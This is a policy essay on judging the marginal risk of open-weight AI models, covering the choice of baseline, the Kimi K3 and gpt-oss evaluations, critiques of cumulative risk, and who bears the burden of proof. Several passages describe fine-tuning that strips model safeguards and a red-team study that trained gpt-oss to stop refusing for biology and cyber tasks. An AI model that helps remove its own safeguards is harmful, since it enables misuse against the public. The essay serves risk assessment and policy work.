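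A measure can also target the wrong models. In 2023, some policymakers wanted to require licences for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that the image models used to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) take far less computing power to train, so such a licence would miss them. This is a strong objection to licensing large models as a way to prevent those images, but a weaker one to licensing meant to prevent cyberattacks, because the models best suited to those attacks tend to need much more computing power.

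### The 2026 debate over open weights

In October 2026 the IWF renewed its call for binding laws that would make technology companies build AI systems incapable of producing abuse imagery. Lawfare's concern is that open models have come close enough to the best closed ones to be "extremely useful" for organising cyberattacks. Nvidia, Microsoft and others, by contrast, signed a letter in the summer defending open weights.

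IWF is right about the scale of the harm, but an open developer could not fully meet its demand. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that people can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make this harder. Removing whole scientific subjects from the training data seems to give lasting protection, but this method has done much less against simpler behaviour such as toxic language. A law could reasonably require developers to remove abuse imagery from their training data, but requiring them to guarantee that nobody could misuse the model would in effect ban open image models.

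Supporters of open weights can no longer say there is little evidence of added risk when the harm is CSAM, but they can argue for narrower measures. The UK, for example, has banned people from modifying or sharing AI models built to produce such imagery, but the ban does not cover general-purpose models. Kapoor and Bommasani had recommended the same kind of target for NCII, calling a crackdown on specially adapted models "feasible and warranted". Campaigners say the UK law is not enough. The IWF's worldwide totals cannot show whether the law works, because offenders in other countries can keep making and sharing such models.

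For cyberattacks, the evidence does not clearly support either side, and a staged release may be a sensible compromise. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer can first give people limited access, watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before it publishes the weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released four increasingly large versions of its GPT-2 language model between February and November and found no evidence of misuse during that time. Staged release lets a developer gather evidence of added risk while it can still decide against full release. It delays open developers somewhat, but does not require them to control what people do after the release.

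### What the six steps leave out

Kapoor and Bommasani acknowledged that their method cannot determine whether a developer should release a model. It has no way to weigh added risk against added benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. Two regulators could therefore agree on all six answers and still disagree about the release. Since the analyst begins by naming a threat, the method also cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. It can show that model developers need to work with social media companies and with sites that host adapted models, such as Civitai, but it cannot ensure that they do.

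The team considered only intentional misuse by people. In a footnote, they set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. This is a serious omission for someone who opposes open release mainly because of that danger, and adding takeover to the list of threats would not easily fix it. There are no past takeovers from which to estimate the existing risk, and clear evidence that open release had added to it might come too late to be useful.

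## How the choice of baseline changes the answer

How much risk a release adds depends on what it is compared with. The usual baselines are the closed models of the day, open models already available to download, and technology that predates modern AI, such as search engines. The same model can look harmless compared with closed models but dangerous compared with search engines.

In July 2026, government testers in Britain and the United States examined Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results support three different answers, depending on the baseline.

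| Baseline | Result for Kimi K3 | How the release looks |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed models | Reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 | Adds little, if attackers can misuse closed models as easily |
| GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model | Reached step 17, against 11 | A clear increase |
| Technology before modern AI | Completed the whole attack by itself in one of ten attempts | A large increase, since older tools needed a skilled operator |

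The simulated network had no active defenders, so the last result does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

Bommasani and colleagues allowed comparisons with both closed models and older technology, but did not say which to use when they give different answers. NTIA later added a comparison with existing open models. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness against existing alternatives.

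The brief's two baselines, closed models and older technology, suit different rules. A lawmaker who wants to treat open models more strictly than closed ones needs the comparison with closed models, because without it there is no reason to think openness is the problem. The comparison with older technology is more useful for a rule that covers all powerful models. The choice also matters more over time. What people could do with a search engine in 2022 is fixed, but closed models improve every few months, so a new open model has to be more and more dangerous to add risk beyond what they already pose.

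### An invented example: ten small steps

In an invented example, the risk of some harm starts at 100, and developers release ten open models in turn, each raising the risk to 10% above its previous level.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 259 | 10% | 159% |

If risk starts at 100 and each of ten releases raises it by 10%, it ends at about 259. A regulator who allows any release that adds less than 15% to the previous level would allow all ten, but one who caps total risk at 150 would block the fifth.

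Each release also adds more than the one before. The first adds 10 points and the tenth adds almost 24, although both count as 10%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring added risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The example leaves out defenders. If they cut the risk by about 9% after each release, it would return to its original level each time. Whether small increases add up unnoticed therefore depends on how fast defences improve.

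### What the critics say

Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed the safety policies of AI developers in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They distinguished a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and found that developers were inconsistent about which they meant. They warned that under a post-AI baseline every model could look safe while the combined risk became unacceptable. They asked companies to state their baseline, disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high, but not to drop the comparison.

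*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter about open models. It rejects any policy that lets a developer justify an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous release, calling this a "slippery slope".

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, looked at a narrower practice, in which companies compare their own risk with that of competitors' models. The researchers work with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. At least six of the thirteen companies that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 made this comparison: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm that doing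 so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Williams and colleagues doubted that a company could know enough about a rival's model and safeguards to make this judgement. Even if it could, the total risk of misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the riskier model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. The argument is weaker still for accidents such as bad health advice, because the harm grows with the number of users. Williams and colleagues compared the companies to the owners of five asbestos mines who employ the same worker in turn, where exposure at any two mines is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that their own precautions would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

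David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the idea of marginal risk. He argues that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused because a second laboratory is just as careless. He adds that developers can keep each increase in risk small by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% in a month together add about 10%. He also argues that, with only three to ten leading developers, each one's added risk should be at least a third to a tenth of the total, which is still far too much if the danger is human extinction.

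A commenter challenged that last calculation with an example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, the first such system decides the outcome, and that system has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger agreed that his sum was too simple, because several developers can each be enough to cause the same disaster, and said he would correct it. He noted that the sum works better when the risks are small.

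The correction arguably helps his broader case. In the commenter's example, the third developer could truthfully report that it added less than three percentage points to a risk of almost 90%. The commenter also accepted that the calculation ignored the possibility of developers agreeing to stop.

The discussion of open models in the second edition of the international report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), repeats the warning about small increases. Bommasani and Kapoor were in the writing group, and two more of the brief's ten authors were senior advisers. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, but the fact that these people worked on both documents suggests that they saw no serious conflict between the warning and the idea of marginal risk.

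### Lawmakers and companies use the idea differently

Most of this criticism concerns AI companies deciding how careful to be with their own models. Bommasani and colleagues were addressing lawmakers considering restrictions on open models, and they asked for evidence that openness itself made matters worse. The brief does not suggest that a company may weaken its safeguards because a competitor has done so.

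The criticism partly applies to the brief too, because a comparison with today's closed models also uses a post-AI baseline. The two uses of this baseline can also reinforce each other. Google DeepMind said in its framework that it might adjust its security if publicly available models with similar abilities had weaker protection, and Microsoft took account of existing open models in its own framework. If a closed developer relaxed its safeguards on those grounds, the next open model would appear to add less risk. Williams and colleagues described policies that would permit a developer to relax its safeguards in this way, but they did not describe a company that had done so.

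Some open developers now use the closed baseline too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) present an approach written by Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They recommend the most intensive checks for an open model that surpasses the leading closed ones, and much lighter checks for one well below them. If this comparison were the only test, a model that needed heavy testing this year might need little next year as closed models improve, although it would be no less dangerous. To guard against this, they set fixed "red lines" that no release may cross and ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends call for a stricter threshold.

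### OpenAI's test of its own open model

In August 2025, OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss and published a study of how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually test whether the released version refuses harmful requests, although an attacker can retrain it. They therefore trained a copy to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

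They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Open models | Generally the most capable; about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on outside tests | No comparison |

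In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and every model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. In biology, the modified model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but did not significantly advance what the best models could do. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of these findings.

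The team did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead and made the model look riskier than it should. The outside biology tests also left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which were released too late.

Other choices make the release look safer. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from the public version by tricking it. This assumes that the closed model's safeguards stop no attempts. If they stop even half, the comparison understates the risk gpt-oss adds, because its own safeguards can be removed. The study also had no pre-AI baseline. Wallace and colleagues compared models with experts but did not test how much further a novice gets with gpt-oss than with a search engine.

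Besides comparing models, the study relied on OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below its "High" danger level in both fields, so a model weaker than o3 probably was too. Wallace and colleagues themselves raised the critics' warning that a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single large jump.

### What a short lag implies

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models lagged closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considered this weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. AISI also cautioned that open models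 might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

Compared with closed models, an open release four to seven months behind gives attackers almost no new ability, but it removes safeguards and lowers the price. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Test scores alone don't measure this price difference, which matters to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of targets.

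If the baseline is earlier open models, the added risk of a new one depends on how often developers release them. When releases are frequent, each model adds little risk over the one before, even if open models as a group are advancing quickly.

Under a pre-AI baseline, the lag between closed and open models serves as a warning. If the best closed models can already do something that society cannot tolerate everyone being able to do, open models may be able to do it within a year. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A regulator could use that time to decide on a limit before an open model reaches it.

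Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws the opposite lesson, that restricting access to a powerful closed model has little point when open ones are catching up. This is persuasive for a single developer, whose restraint may gain only a few months. A lawmaker's position is different because a law covers a whole series of releases, and its effect is the difference between having that series and not having it. But GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies, and an American or British law against publishing weights would not stop their release, so the fair baseline for such a law is a world in which foreign open models continue to appear.

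### The defenders' replies

Defenders of open release answer that closed models are a poor safety baseline because their safeguards also fail. OpenAI's study offers some support for this, since the public version of o3 refused only 0.7% of the cybersecurity tasks. But closed developers can still respond to misuse after release, so weak safeguards narrow the safety gap between open and closed models without eliminating it.

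They can also point out that the framework permits several baselines, so an analyst worried about accumulation can use older technology. This is true, but a developer who is allowed to choose the baseline will be tempted to pick the most flattering one. A rule based on marginal risk should therefore specify the baseline, and preferably require results for more than one.

Their third reply is that withholding a model means losing its benefits. Open models help with privacy and research, and AISI notes that no supplier can change or withdraw one that an organisation relies on. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt open models and run them on their own systems when responding to an attack. These benefits also depend on the baseline. If a similar open model already exists, releasing a new one adds little risk but also little benefit.

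### Who should have to prove what

Bommasani and colleagues wanted more rigorous evidence of risk before lawmakers intervened. In practice, this lets developers release models until someone shows they are harmful. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and calls for developers to provide assurances before they publish powerful models.

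The case for caution is that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. Waiting six months gives up six months of benefits, whereas a mistaken release may do harm for years. However, waiting helps only if someone uses the time to gather evidence, and it helps much less if another developer is about to publish an equivalent model. Rules can also be hard to reverse, so lawmakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work. If they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma".

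The answer should depend on how bad the harm could be. For scam emails, where society can notice the damage and respond, it is reasonable to allow release on weak evidence. For help with biological weapons, one mistake could be catastrophic, so the developer should have to show before release that a retrained version of its model stays below a fixed level of danger. Like other testing duties, this one need not fall harder on open developers as a group, but it would be expensive. Few small developers could imitate an attacker with a million-dollar computing budget, so lawmakers would need to limit the duty to the most capable models or have a public body such as AISI run the tests.
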